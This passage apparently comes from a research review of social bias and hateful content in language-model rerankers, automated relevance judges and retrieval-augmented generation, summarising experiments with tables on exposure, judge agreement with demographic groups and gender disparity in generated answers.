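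The query was harmless and the hateful sentence was irrelevant to it, so the problem with the historian's search does not apply here. A system that took harm into account should rank or grade the hateful version lower than the random one.

| Model | Result counted | Hateful sentence | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (reranker) | In the top five | 68.9% | 68.0% |
| MonoT5-base (reranker) | In the top five | 68.0% | 64.7% |
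| MonoT5-large (reranker) | In the top five | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| RankT5-base (reranker) | In the top five | 90.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | Grade 3 | 41.4% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o (judge) | Grade 2 or 3 | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | Grade 3 | 26.7% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | Grade 2 or 3 | 59.4% | 62.6% |

All four rerankers put the hateful version in the top five at least as often as the random one. MiniLM and the two MonoT5 models ranked the hateful version first less often than the random one (0.2% of cases against 0.6% to 1.2%), while RankT5 ranked it first slightly more often (15.1% against 13.2%). The five embedding models, which would supply the candidate pool, also put the hateful version in their top five more often, by 2.5 to 9.3 percentage points. A first search with these models would therefore not screen out such passages before reranking.

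These differences may come from topic rather than a preference for hateful text. A random web sentence has its own topic, such as mortgage rates, and may make the passage less relevant to the query than a general insult would. Harmless sentences about the same religious or ethnic groups would have been a closer comparison, because they would differ from the hateful ones mainly in tone.

The four rerankers are small models trained on search data, not instruction-tuned language models. The largest has 770 million parameters, and all of them score one passage at a time. The evidence on instruction-tuned models therefore comes from the two judges. Tamber and Lin did not test pairwise or listwise rerankers, or judges that reason before they answer.

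GPT-4o was the only model that clearly marked down the hateful version, usually by one grade. It gave a 2 to 54.6% of the hateful passages and 35.8% of the random ones, and a 0 or 1 to only 4.0% and 1.1% respectively. If a search engine sorted passages by these grades, most of the hateful ones would rank below clean passages with a 3 but above everything with a 1 or 0. On a topic with few good answers, they could still reach the top of the results. Llama-3.1-8B hardly distinguished the two versions.

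However, the judges were following their instructions. Their prompt did not mention harm. It defined a 3 as a passage dedicated to the query and a 2 as one whose answer may be unclear or "hidden amongst extraneous information". A good answer with one unrelated sentence therefore correctly gets a 2, however hateful the sentence is. Giving a 3 was the mistake, and GPT-4o made it more often when the added sentence was random than when it was hateful. The 96.0% shows how GPT-4o grades when the definition of relevance leaves out harm, not whether it noticed the hatred.

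### Telling the judge to consider harm

Tamber and Lin then added two instructions to GPT-4o's prompt, one to give a 0 to any passage with harmful content that was irrelevant to the query and the other not to give a 3 to a passage with completely unrelated content. The first is a reasonable attempt to separate harm from relevance, because the historian's pamphlet would keep its grade.

The test varied the position and number of inserted sentences, so its starting figures differ from those in the table. On the 2019 queries, the share of hateful passages with a grade of 2 or 3 fell from 76.9% to 16.9%, and the share with a 3 fell from 24.0% to 0.9%. Results for the 2020 queries were similar, with 17.3% still receiving a 2 or 3. For passages with random sentences, the share with a 3 fell from 42.5% to 9.8% on the 2019 queries, but 89.5% still received at least a 2, as the instructions allowed.

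The new prompt moved GPT-4o's grades further from those of human assessors. The average distance between the two rose from 0.563 to 0.637 on the 2019 queries and from 0.461 to 0.564 on the 2020 queries. The increase is equivalent to an error of one extra grade on about one passage in 14 for 2019 and one in ten for 2020.

It is unclear which instruction caused the extra error, because the researchers tested both together and did not examine the passages where the judge and the human grades differed. The rule against giving a 3 to passages with unrelated content may be responsible, since ordinary web text often includes an advertisement or a stray sentence. Some of the disagreement could be desirable, because the human grades measured relevance alone, and a judge that rightly gave a 0 to a relevant but hateful passage would be counted as wrong. Testing each instruction separately, with human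 labels for both relevance and harm, would settle both questions.

The models are old by the standards of late 2026 (the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024), and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with current language models, dedicated rerankers or decision models. Newer models may have had more safety training, but that may not carry over to ranking. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, found that safety training transferred poorly to search models built on safety-trained language models. Hateful passages near the top can also affect answers generated from search results, since the models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) gave the most harmful answers when a supplied document contained the harmful content.

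### Ranking posts by harm

Language models can push hateful text down a ranking when the task is to find it. Oak and colleagues adapted pairwise ranking for this purpose. They gave a model two social media posts and asked which was more harmful, with "none" as a third possible answer. A post gained a point each time the model named it, and the system sorted the list so that posts with the fewest points came first. Without the "none" option, the model would have to call one of two harmless posts the more harmful, and some harmless posts would rank lower for no reason.

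The researchers tested three prompts. One let the model decide what counts as harm, another defined six kinds, and the third gave examples. Each list had 20 items in random order. The lists of hate speech posts and toxic comments each had six harmful items, and the video lists had between two and ten. The researchers compared their main model, GPT-3.5, with two dedicated classifiers: OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit.

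The table shows the average rank of the first harmful item in lists with six harmful items, calculated from the published scores. A perfect order would put that item at rank 15.

| Method | Hate speech posts | Toxic comments | Harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original random order | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 13.6 | 10.0 | 4.1 |
| Perspective | 13.1 | 13.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5, harm not defined | 13.9 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
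| GPT-3.5, harm defined | 13.9 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 13.9 | 7.7 | 5.4 |

On the hate speech posts, GPT-3.5 did about as well as the classifiers, and all the methods scored so close to perfect that the dataset barely distinguishes them. On the toxic comments, GPT-3.5 was clearly worse. Oak and colleagues call these results comparable, and the EWN scores are close, at 0.982 for the best version of GPT-3.5 and 0.990 for Perspective. But EWN gives very little weight to anything below the first few ranks, so it barely reflects a difference of almost five places in where the first toxic comment appears.

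The paper suggests that Perspective did so well on these comments because Jigsaw also published the dataset and may have trained Perspective on it. This is plausible but does not explain why OpenAI's service also beat GPT-3.5.

GPT-3.5 led on the videos, where harm included clickbait, misinformation and addictive content as well as hatred. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because toxicity scorers are not designed to flag a politely worded financial scam. But it does show that language models can have an advantage, since they can apply a new definition of harm without retraining. Llama 2, however, ranked the videos worse than random order when given the definition, with an EWN of 0.631 compared with 0.710. Mistral-7B reached 0.824 with examples, compared with 0.864 for GPT-3.5.

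The published TP-5 and TP-10 values do not fit the paper's definition of them as the harmless share of the top five or ten items. If 30% of the items are harmful, about 70% of the top ten should be harmless in a random order, but the paper reports values near 0.5, whether 10% or 50% of the items are harmful. The values would make sense as the share of harmful items that fall outside the top ten. If so, GPT-3.5 left at least 17% of the toxic comments in the top ten, OpenAI's service about 10% and Perspective 2%.

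Together with GPT-4o's response to the extra instructions, these results suggest that judges grade hateful passages highly mainly because the prompt does not mention harm. The models seem able to recognise most openly hateful text. However, the social media lists had no query, so Oak and colleagues did not measure whether the reordered posts still answered a searcher's question. Their prompt would put the pamphlet at the bottom for both the historian and the editor. The method also requires many model calls, with 380 needed to compare every pair of 20 posts in both orders.

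### When a filter flags harmless text

Any system that demotes hateful text will also demote some harmless text. Tamber and Lin trained two small classifiers to detect passages with inserted content, one on random sentences and the other on hateful sentences from the ToxiGen dataset. The second classifier missed at most 1.6% of the passages with hateful insertions on six of seven test collections, but 5.3% on the seventh, TREC-COVID, which contains research articles about the coronavirus.

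On most collections, the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.4% to 1.5% of ordinary passages. The exception was FiQA, a collection of informal posts about finance, where this classifier flagged 12.6% and the one trained on random sentences flagged only 3.2%. Tamber and Lin hypothesize that the classifier mistook coarse language in the posts for inserted hateful text. They counted every flagged passage in the original collection as an error, though some of the flagged posts may contain real abuse. A general toxicity filter has a broader task, and its error rate on the same posts could be higher or lower.

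When hateful text is rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most flagged passages aren't hateful. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is hateful and the classifier catches nearly all the hateful ones. It would correctly flag about 58 of FiQA's 57,638 passages and wrongly flag more than 7,000, so less than 1% of the flagged passages would be hateful. In the main web collection, which has 8.8 million passages and a false alarm rate of 0.7%, only about one flagged passage in eight would be hateful.

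These errors can also create the unequal exposure measured in earlier sections. A biography of a female agronomist might quote the insults she faced, and a filter that reacts to those insults would rank the biography lower. This would protect nobody and would penalize her for having been abused. In the earlier example of ten agronomists, moving the woman at rank 2 to rank 10 would lower the women's exposure ratio from 0.76 to 0.60.

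Dialects carry a similar risk. If a word is used mostly as an insult in the training data but in a friendly way within one community, a filter may flag that community's ordinary conversation. Oak and colleagues warn that language models could marginalise minority perspectives and controversial opinions in this way. They used a collection of toxic comments built to study unintended bias in toxicity classifiers. It includes labels for comments that mention a race or gender, but they did not use these labels to compare error rates between groups. Neither they nor Tamber and Lin tested dialects. The objection is well founded in principle, but these experiments do not show how large the problem is for search.

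The harm from wrongly flagging a document depends on what the system does with it. Oak and colleagues chose to move flagged posts down instead of deleting them, partly to preserve freedom of expression, so someone who scrolls far enough can still find a wrongly flagged post. This approach offers less protection in a search engine that shows ten results per page or passes only the top five to a language model, because moving a document below that cutoff has much the same effect as deleting it.

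### Offensive text written by the model

Rerankers that explain their decisions could also write offensive text. Many studies have measured how often instruction-tuned models write toxic text in general. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, gave small open models 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke toxic replies. A classifier scored up to 50 tokens (a few dozen words) of each reply. They also retrained the instruction-tuned models with LoRA on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers with no intentionally toxic content. The table shows the share of toxic replies at each stage.

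| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | After further training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not available | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not available | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Instruction tuning lowered toxicity in all four models where a comparison was possible, but not for every topic. On the 100 prompts about gender, toxic replies from Llama-2-7B rose from 7% to 15%, although a difference of eight replies could be due to chance.

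The further training removed most of the benefit in three of these four models, and Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than before its instruction tuning. This matters for search because developers often adapt a general model by training it further for relevance, and the model may become less safe even if the training data is harmless. Dolly contains no ranking tasks, though, so the experiment cannot show whether training on search data would have the same effect. If the ranker returns only a score, users also would not see any increase in toxic writing.

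The risk is more relevant to reasoning rerankers such as Rank1, which may have to write about hateful passages. The closest available comparison is the experiment's set of prompts most likely to provoke toxic replies, where 7.2% of replies from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B were toxic, compared with 1.0% on randomly chosen prompts. Continuing a toxic text is a different task from judging its relevance, so these figures are not estimates for rerankers.

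No one appears to have checked whether the explanations that reasoning rerankers write contain offensive text. Samuel and colleagues compared how reasoning and non-reasoning rerankers distribute exposure, but measuring exposure requires only the final ranking. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) comes closer, since it asked relevance judges to support each "relevant" verdict with excerpts from the document. However, it tested whether the judges had found the right evidence, not whether their explanations were offensive.

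A toxicity classifier alone could not establish whether these reasons are offensive. To explain why the pamphlet answers the historian's query, a reranker would probably have to quote or summarise the pamphlet's claims about women, so a human reader would need to check whether the explanation attributed the prejudice to the pamphlet or endorsed it.

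## Whose judgements automated relevance judges reproduce

A biased relevance judge can have a wider effect than a biased ranker, which affects the people who use one search engine. Researchers use the judge's grades to choose between rankers, and developers use them to train new ones, so its bias can affect many search engines.

In the earlier example, a judge gives male agronomists a 3 and equally relevant women a 2. With equal grades, any order of the ten agronomists would have an nDCG of 1.00. With the judge's grades, a list with all the men first scores 1.00, the mixed list from earlier sections scores 0.97, and a list with all the women first scores 0.89. A developer who chooses the ranker with the best score will therefore choose the one that favours men.

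The effect also depends on whether the grades fall on the same side of the cutoff for relevance. Evaluations often count grades of 2 and 3 as relevant and grades of 0 and 1 as irrelevant, which would remove the effect of this judge's bias. But if the judge gave the men a 2 and the women a 1, every woman would count as irrelevant.

### An early warning and a partial test

Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, warned that automated judges might carry over biases from their training, such as by rating scientific documents as relevant and informally written ones as less so. They also noted that many language models learn from very similar web text, so several models may make the same errors.

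People disagree about relevance too, but Faggioli and colleagues note that this usually doesn't affect an evaluation unless the disagreement has a systematic cause. When many assessors share the work, one person's leanings affect only some of the grades, whereas a single model may grade everything, so its leanings push all the grades in the same direction.

In the researchers' own experiment, GPT-3.5 regraded the results of a 2021 search competition for about one cent per grade, compared with 25 cents for a human grade in a similar project. When they reduced the grades to relevant or irrelevant, GPT-3.5's agreement with the human assessors had a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. An older study found 0.52 between two sets of human judgements. These figures do not show whether GPT-3.5 agreed more with some groups of people than with others.

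In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a small part of the warning about style. They rewrote passages in the active voice and in the passive voice, which is common in scientific writing. Four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters showed no preference for either version. The test did not cover slang or dialect, so most of the warning about informal language remains untested.

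The models gave lower grades to shortened passages, even though another language model had confirmed that the meaning was the same. If the biographies of women in a collection are shorter than those of men, a judge could grade the women's biographies lower because of length alone.

### Relevance judged from different points of view

Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, tested whether relevance grades change when a model judges as a particular person. They added a role to the UMBRELA prompt and had six models grade short summaries of the documents. For the query "should teachers notify parents about state testing?", the roles included a single parent campaigning for education reform, a sociology professor and a designer of nightclub interiors. In other roles, the model had to check evidence or act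 as a professional search rater.

Most grades stayed close to those from the standard prompt. To see whether the changes mattered, the researchers ranked the competing search systems by each judge's grades and compared that order with the one from human grades. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With Llama-3.1-70B, tau was between 0.91 and 0.96 for every role. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, tau on one of the two test collections fell from 0.90 under the standard prompt to between 0.63 and 0.85 with the roles. On average, GPT-4o's grades moved further from the human ones with every role.

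The roles exclude gender, race and other demographic attributes by design. The study therefore shows that a role can disturb a small judge's relevance grades, but it does not show whose grades a judge reproduces when it has no role.

### Labels compared with those of social groups

Three other studies compared models with annotators whose backgrounds were known. They used labels on which people often disagree, such as "toxic", "polite" or "sexist", and none tested document relevance.

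Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, used four datasets: two of toxic comments, one of offensive comments and one of emails of varying politeness. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled each text with three prompts, producing about 75,000 labels. The researchers then estimated how an annotator's gender, race and education affected the chance that a model would choose the same label as that annotator.

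The estimated probability that a model agreed with a given group of annotators ranged from 0.46 to 0.55. The models agreed more with White annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Whether they agreed more with men or women also depended on the dataset. Disagreement among annotators predicted a model's agreement with them far better than the annotators' backgrounds did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is "not a substantial concern".

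Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, reached a less reassuring conclusion in September 2026. They tested 23 open models on offensive comments, polite emails and intimate social media posts, all rated on a five-point scale. Instead of counting matching labels, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five answers with the shares of a group's annotators who chose them:

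similarity = 1 − (probability that has to move × number of steps it has to move) / 4

The product is added up over all the moves needed to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and moving a third of the probability by one step lowers the score by about 0.08. This measure can detect differences that don't show up in an average. For one comment about laws on women's bodies, four men and four women gave the same average rating, but the men's ratings fell on two neighbouring points near the middle of the scale, while the women's ranged from one end to the other.

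When the prompt mentioned no demographic group, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. For instruction-tuned models, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one step on the rating scale. Part of the gap may arise because each text had fewer Black annotators, and a distribution based on few ratings is uneven and harder to match. Equalising the number of annotators narrowed the gaps, but the instruction-tuned models still came closest to White annotators. The gap between men and women was below 0.01.

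The researchers then told the models to answer as a member of a particular group. This brought five of the 12 instruction-tuned models closer to the groups they were meant to represent, moved five further away and left two unchanged. The average effect was small, but its direction differed between groups. Answering as a White person or a man brought the models slightly closer to those annotators, but answering as a Black person lowered the similarity to Black annotators by 0.033. The drop was 0.074 on offensiveness, and 0.087 for Black women.

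The models' ratings seem to have exaggerated differences between groups or shown differences that didn't exist. On a scale from 0 to 1, women rated the comments only 0.003 more offensive than the average annotator did, but telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. Black annotators rated the comments 0.052 more offensive than average, while telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080.

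Eleven of the models were also available in a base version, without instruction tuning. For the base versions, naming a group improved the match with every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the uneven effect. This does not mean that instruction tuning made the models more biased in general, because when no group was named, the base models had a larger gap between White and Black annotators (0.089) and gave ratings further from people's overall. Some of the base models' improvement also had little to do with the group, since they had rated comments as too offensive and naming almost any group lowered their ratings.

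Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues (2025) present *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* as a step towards relevance judging, but the task was to decide whether a tweet was sexist. Three women and three men had labelled each of 7,958 tweets. The researchers measured the models' agreement with these labels using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. All five models agreed more with the women's labels than with the men's. GPT-3.5 had the highest agreement (0.415 with women and 0.371 with men) and GPT-4o the lowest (0.228 and 0.191).

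Telling a model to answer as a woman raised its agreement with women in three of the five models, but it also raised agreement with men in all three. The personas hardly changed whose views the models matched, since the gap between agreement with women and agreement with men stayed between 0.033 and 0.044 for every model, whether the prompt named a woman, a man or nobody.

The gap could also arise without a preference for women's views. If the women labelled the tweets more consistently than the men, any reasonable labeller would agree with the women more often. The study did not compare agreement among the women with agreement among the men.

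### Where the studies clash

The table shows what each study tested. Only the last row concerns document relevance.

| Study | What the models judged | Whose labels they matched best | Effect of a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Toxicity, offensiveness, politeness | Varied between datasets | Not tested |
| Occhipinti and colleagues | Offensiveness, politeness, intimacy | White and college-educated annotators | Closer to some groups, further from others |
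| Magnossão de Paula and colleagues | Sexism | Women | Inconsistent |
| Mohtadi and colleagues | Relevance | Not tested | Small in large models, larger in small ones |

On race, the first two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both used the same collections of offensive comments and polite emails, and in both collections the models were closer to White annotators. The opposite result comes from a toxicity dataset that only Brown and colleagues used. They also put all non-White annotators into one group, which could hide a gap that affects Black annotators more than Asian ones. And they counted only exact matches with individual labels, which could hide a difference in how far the model's ratings were from each group's labels.

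The conflicting findings on education are harder to explain. On the same offensive comments, Brown and colleagues found that models agreed less with college-educated annotators, while Occhipinti and colleagues found that models matched this group most closely across their three tasks.

The results on gender probably depend on the task. A model that agrees more with women's labels than men's when judging sexism will not necessarily do so when judging the politeness of emails.

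### How far this applies to relevance

The gaps may be smaller for relevance judgements, because whether a biography is about an agronomist depends much less on the reader's background than whether a joke is offensive. But deciding whether a tweet is sexist is closer to the gender-bias labelling that Mousavian and colleagues tested than to grading a passage on crop rotation.

The gap could be larger when relevance is a matter of opinion. For the query "problems facing women in farming", one reader might consider an article on childcare highly relevant and another might consider it off topic. A judge that reproduces one group's view would reward rankers that suit that group. The studies of sensitive labels make this plausible, but they are not enough to predict the size or direction of the gap. They do give good reason to doubt that adding "you are a Black woman" to a relevance prompt would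 produce the grades that Black women would give.

To measure the effect directly, researchers would need people from different groups to grade the relevance of the same documents to the same queries. Comparing an automated judge with one official set of human grades is not enough, because those grades may also be biased. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that stereotypes about women influence people's relevance judgements.

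### Judges that grade too generously

Automated judges often give higher grades than people do. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the four models gave 45% to 67% of passages a higher grade than the human assessors had, and only 5% to 12% a lower one. Irrelevant passages rarely got a 3 but often got a 1 or a 2. The models' confidence was about the same for wrong grades as for right ones, so a search company could not find the errors by rechecking only the uncertain grades.

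Newer models also grade generously. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of Brazilian legal search, every model used the grade "irrelevant" less often than any human annotator did, and the upward bias was especially strong in gpt-5-mini. But in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), the model chose "not relevant" more often than the human assessors did.

A judge that raises all grades by a similar amount may still put search systems in the right order. In *NormasTCU*, one model had a stronger upward bias than deepseek-3.2 but often ranked the systems more accurately. Raising grades is a bigger problem when the judge does it mainly for poor documents, because this makes unfair rankings look better than they are.

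Suppose five women deserve a grade of 3 and five men deserve a 1, but a ranker puts all the men first. With correct grades, its nDCG would be 0.74. If the judge gives the men a 2 instead, the score rises to 0.89, which removes more than half of the penalty for ranking the women last. Generous grading may also partly explain why judges gave hateful passages high grades.

### When a language model judges a language model's ranking

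An automated judge and a ranker both predict how relevant a document is to a query. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) therefore argues that a judge's grades amount to the output of another pointwise ranker and cannot serve as a gold standard. Faggioli and colleagues had warned that if the same model ranks and judges, its ranking could look perfect, while systems that work differently might score too low.

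Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, studied this problem with Google's Gemini models as judges. They compared ordinary rerankers with "oracle" rankings they built from the human relevance labels. The best oracle sorted the candidates by those labels, and the others contained deliberate errors. The table shows nDCG for the top ten results on the 2019 queries.

| Ranking | Human grades | Grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro |
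|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Pairwise ranking with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Ideal order by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Ideal order, best and worst documents swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Ideal order, best two and worst two swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 |

The ideal order scored far higher than any reranker under the human grades, but lower than every language model reranker in the test under Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades. Some of those rerankers were built on the much older T5 model. Gemini ordered the oracle rankings reasonably well among themselves, with a Kendall's tau of 0.60 for the 2019 queries and 0.87 for the 2020 queries. When the comparison also included BM25 and the language model rerankers, tau fell to 0.08 and 0.14.

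A preference for AI-written text does not seem to be the reason. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the rewritten versions higher. The rerankers and the judge seem to rate the same documents as relevant, rather than share a preference for a writing style.

Balog and colleagues call this a bias towards language model rankers, but that description assumes the human labels are right. The oracle rankings reproduce any mistakes in those labels, so scoring them against the human grades cannot reveal the mistakes. If the rerankers found good documents that the assessors had underrated, an accurate judge would also prefer the rerankers. An independent group of people would have to regrade the disputed documents to settle the question.

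Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, used eight rerankers to judge their own and each other's rankings. Each judge tended to give the highest score to its own ranking and the next highest to rerankers from its own family. The first result is almost inevitable, because if a reranker's score determines both the order and the relevance label, the documents it labels relevant will always be at the top of its own list.

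Judges built on MonoT5 and RankLLaMA rated each other's families well but gave much lower scores to Rank1, which reasons before it answers, sometimes placing it close to BM25. The human grades were also an imperfect standard here, because assessors had never judged 12% to 29% of the documents in Rank1's top ten.

Circular evaluation also encourages cheating. Balog and colleagues describe a TREC competition entry built to exploit automatic grading. It ranked 5th by the automatic grades and 28th by the human ones.

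### How a shared bias can escape notice

Neither experiment on circular evaluation measured social bias, but both suggest how it could go unnoticed. A ranker that puts men first loses points only if the judge gives equally relevant women equal grades. If the judge also favours men, the ranking gets a perfect score, as in the example at the start of this section.

Using a judge model from another company may do little to avoid shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

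In the study, 20 models also rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The differences between their ratings and human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for an average pair of models. This figure probably overstates how much the models' errors are shared, because a mistake in the human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

In a simulated job market, each of 20 employers picked one of these models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable, but the result shows that applicants get little protection when employers use different models.

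*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev. The task was grading against written criteria, not judging relevance. The study could not determine whether the errors came from similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

A biased judge can distort a fairness score. The target exposure in the Fair Ranking Track depends partly on each group's share of the relevant documents. If a judge wrongly marks two of the five female agronomists as irrelevant, women's share of the relevant biographies falls from 50% to 37.5%. Averaging this with an equal share, as the track did for gender, gives a target of 44%. The mixed list, which gives women 43% of the exposure, would nearly meet that target and so look fair, although the correct target is 50%.

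A counterfactual test that changes only the name and pronouns in a biography could expose this kind of bias, but none of the studies in this section used one on a relevance judge.

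## When a model writes an answer from the ranked documents

A RAG system passes only a few top documents, often five, to a language model called the generator, and the reader sees only the answer it writes. Suppose a ranker puts the five male agronomists above the five women. In an ordinary search that lists all ten, the women's exposure ratio is 0.54, and a reader who scrolls down can still find them. If the generator receives only the top five documents, the ratio is 0, and the reader can't tell from the answer that the collection held five more people.

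The usual exposure weights are also not justified here, because they model human attention, while a generator processes every document in its prompt. *Who Benefits from RAG?* therefore gives these documents equal exposure and tests separately whether the answer draws on each one.

To measure gender bias in the answers, researchers often use questions with two correct people. A question might ask whether Anna or Martin is relevant to "Agriculture", with "Both", "Neither" and "Insufficient information to decide" as further options. Both are agronomists, so "Both" is correct. Group disparity is the difference in how often the system names only one of them:

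group disparity = share of replies naming only the man − share naming only the woman

If the system names only the man in 12% of replies and only the woman in 10%, the disparity is 0.02. A positive value means the system favours men. A system that always answered "Neither" would have a disparity of 0, so disparity should be reported with an accuracy score.

### How bias passes from the documents to the answer

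Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?*, built 4,800 questions of this kind from the 2022 TREC Fair Ranking data. In one test, they gave the generator, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the articles about both candidates and changed only their order. The answers favoured men by 13.3 percentage points when the man's article came first and by 0.9 points when the woman's did, a shift of about 12 points. The midpoint still favours men by about 7 points, which suggests that the generator was itself biased towards men. These figures are shares of the correct replies, and Wu and colleagues counted a reply as correct even if it named only one person.

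Retrieval sometimes made the bias smaller. On questions about location, Llama favoured non-Europeans by 0.119 without documents and Europeans by 0.029 with five. Retrieval did more harm when neither candidate was relevant. In the gender test, it cut the share of correct replies from 52% to 22% and raised women's share of the wrongly named candidates from 53% to 58%.

The content of the documents matters as well as their order. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) gave 16 generators ten retrieved sentences and questions that the text did not answer. One question mentions a man and a woman who were late and asks which of them was the secretary. The bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones. When all the retrieved sentences came from a collection of stereotypes, the gender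 score rose for every generator, from 2.1 to 9.7 for OpenAI's o4-mini and from −0.5 to 12.2 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B.

Sentences that reversed the stereotypes lowered the score for 13 of the 16 generators, but o4-mini's score rose to 4.8. The documents had much less influence when the question contained the answer. They were bare claims, for example that women cannot drive, so they were probably more extreme than most search results.

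Removing biased documents may not be enough to keep answers fair. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, found that answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less fair in several categories, including age and gender, even when every document was unbiased. With documents in the prompt, the models answered "I do not know" less often and guessed more. However, the unbiased documents for these questions were examples in which one person was the right answer, which may have encouraged the models to name someone. Ordinary articles might not have this effect.

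Hu and colleagues also report that adding a reranker made no significant difference to how toxic the answers were. This is weak evidence about rerankers in general, because every document in the test collection was toxic, so choosing five out of ten could hardly make the answer safer. Summarising the documents before passing them to the model reduced toxicity the most.

### Opposite disparities that cancel out

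Group disparities on different topics can cancel out in an average, as exposure ratios can. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using nine topics from the TREC data. They used the TREC questions of Wu and colleagues and a second dataset, RoMQA, whose questions each have several correct answers, all of them people. In their system, an embedding model retrieved 30 documents, a small dedicated reranker chose five, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answer.

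The table shows the group disparity for each topic. The "retrieval gap" is how many percentage points more often the man's article was among the five documents than the woman's.

| Topic | RoMQA disparity | RoMQA retrieval gap | TREC disparity | TREC retrieval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors and filmmakers | +0.0211 | −1.7 | +0.0385 | +1.2 |
| Computer science | −0.0072 | −2.2 | +0.0002 | −0.2 |
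| Former countries | −0.0121 | −0.7 | +0.0083 | −11.2 |
| Human rights | −0.0356 | −2.2 | −0.0073 | +0.6 |
| Literature | +0.0024 | −0.4 | −0.0031 | −1.2 |
| Medicine | +0.0046 | −2.8 | +0.0343 | +2.6 |
| Netherlands | +0.0194 | −1.0 | −0.0049 | −2.8 |
| Sociology | −0.0092 | −2.5 | +0.0396 | +6.8 |
| Southeast Asia | −0.0409 | +1.9 | +0.0043 | −2.9 |

Park and colleagues use five of the nine RoMQA topics to show how disparities in opposite directions cancel out. The signed average for the five was −0.0004, which looks neutral, but the average size of the disparity, ignoring direction, was 0.0175. The five exclude Southeast Asia, the topic with the largest disparity. Across all nine topics, the signed average is −0.0064 and the average size is 0.0169, so the disparities cancel only partly. They cancel more fully when each question, rather than each topic, is weighted equally, with the system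 naming only the man in 9.3% of replies and only the woman in 9.2%.

Disparities do not always cancel out, either. On TREC, most of the disparity favoured men, with a signed average of 0.0122 and an average size of 0.0156. When Park and colleagues replaced the generator with the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the disparity favoured women on all nine RoMQA topics, so nothing cancelled out.

The answers did not reliably favour the group whose articles were retrieved more often. In RoMQA, the system found the women's articles more often on eight of the nine topics, yet its answers favoured men on four. For TREC questions about former countries, it found the woman's article in 92% of cases and the man's in 81%, but the answers slightly favoured men. Retrieval and the answers favoured the same group on four topics in RoMQA and five in TREC, about as often as expected by chance.

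Retrieval still matters. The three largest disparities in TREC all favoured men, and on all three topics the system retrieved the men's articles more often. Several of the other disparities are too small for their direction to mean much.

### Training the reranker on the generator's replies

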